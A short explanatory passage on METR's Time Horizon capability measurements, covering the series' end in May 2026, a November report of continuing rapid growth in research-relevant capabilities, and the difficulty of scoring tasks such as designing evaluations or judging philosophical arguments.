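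The Time Horizon 1.1 series ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's updated chart, which includes longer tasks, still shows some capabilities growing exponentially.

The update also included tasks that software can't easily score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Extending a horizon to such tasks requires a success rate, which no one can calculate until people agree on what counts as a good result.
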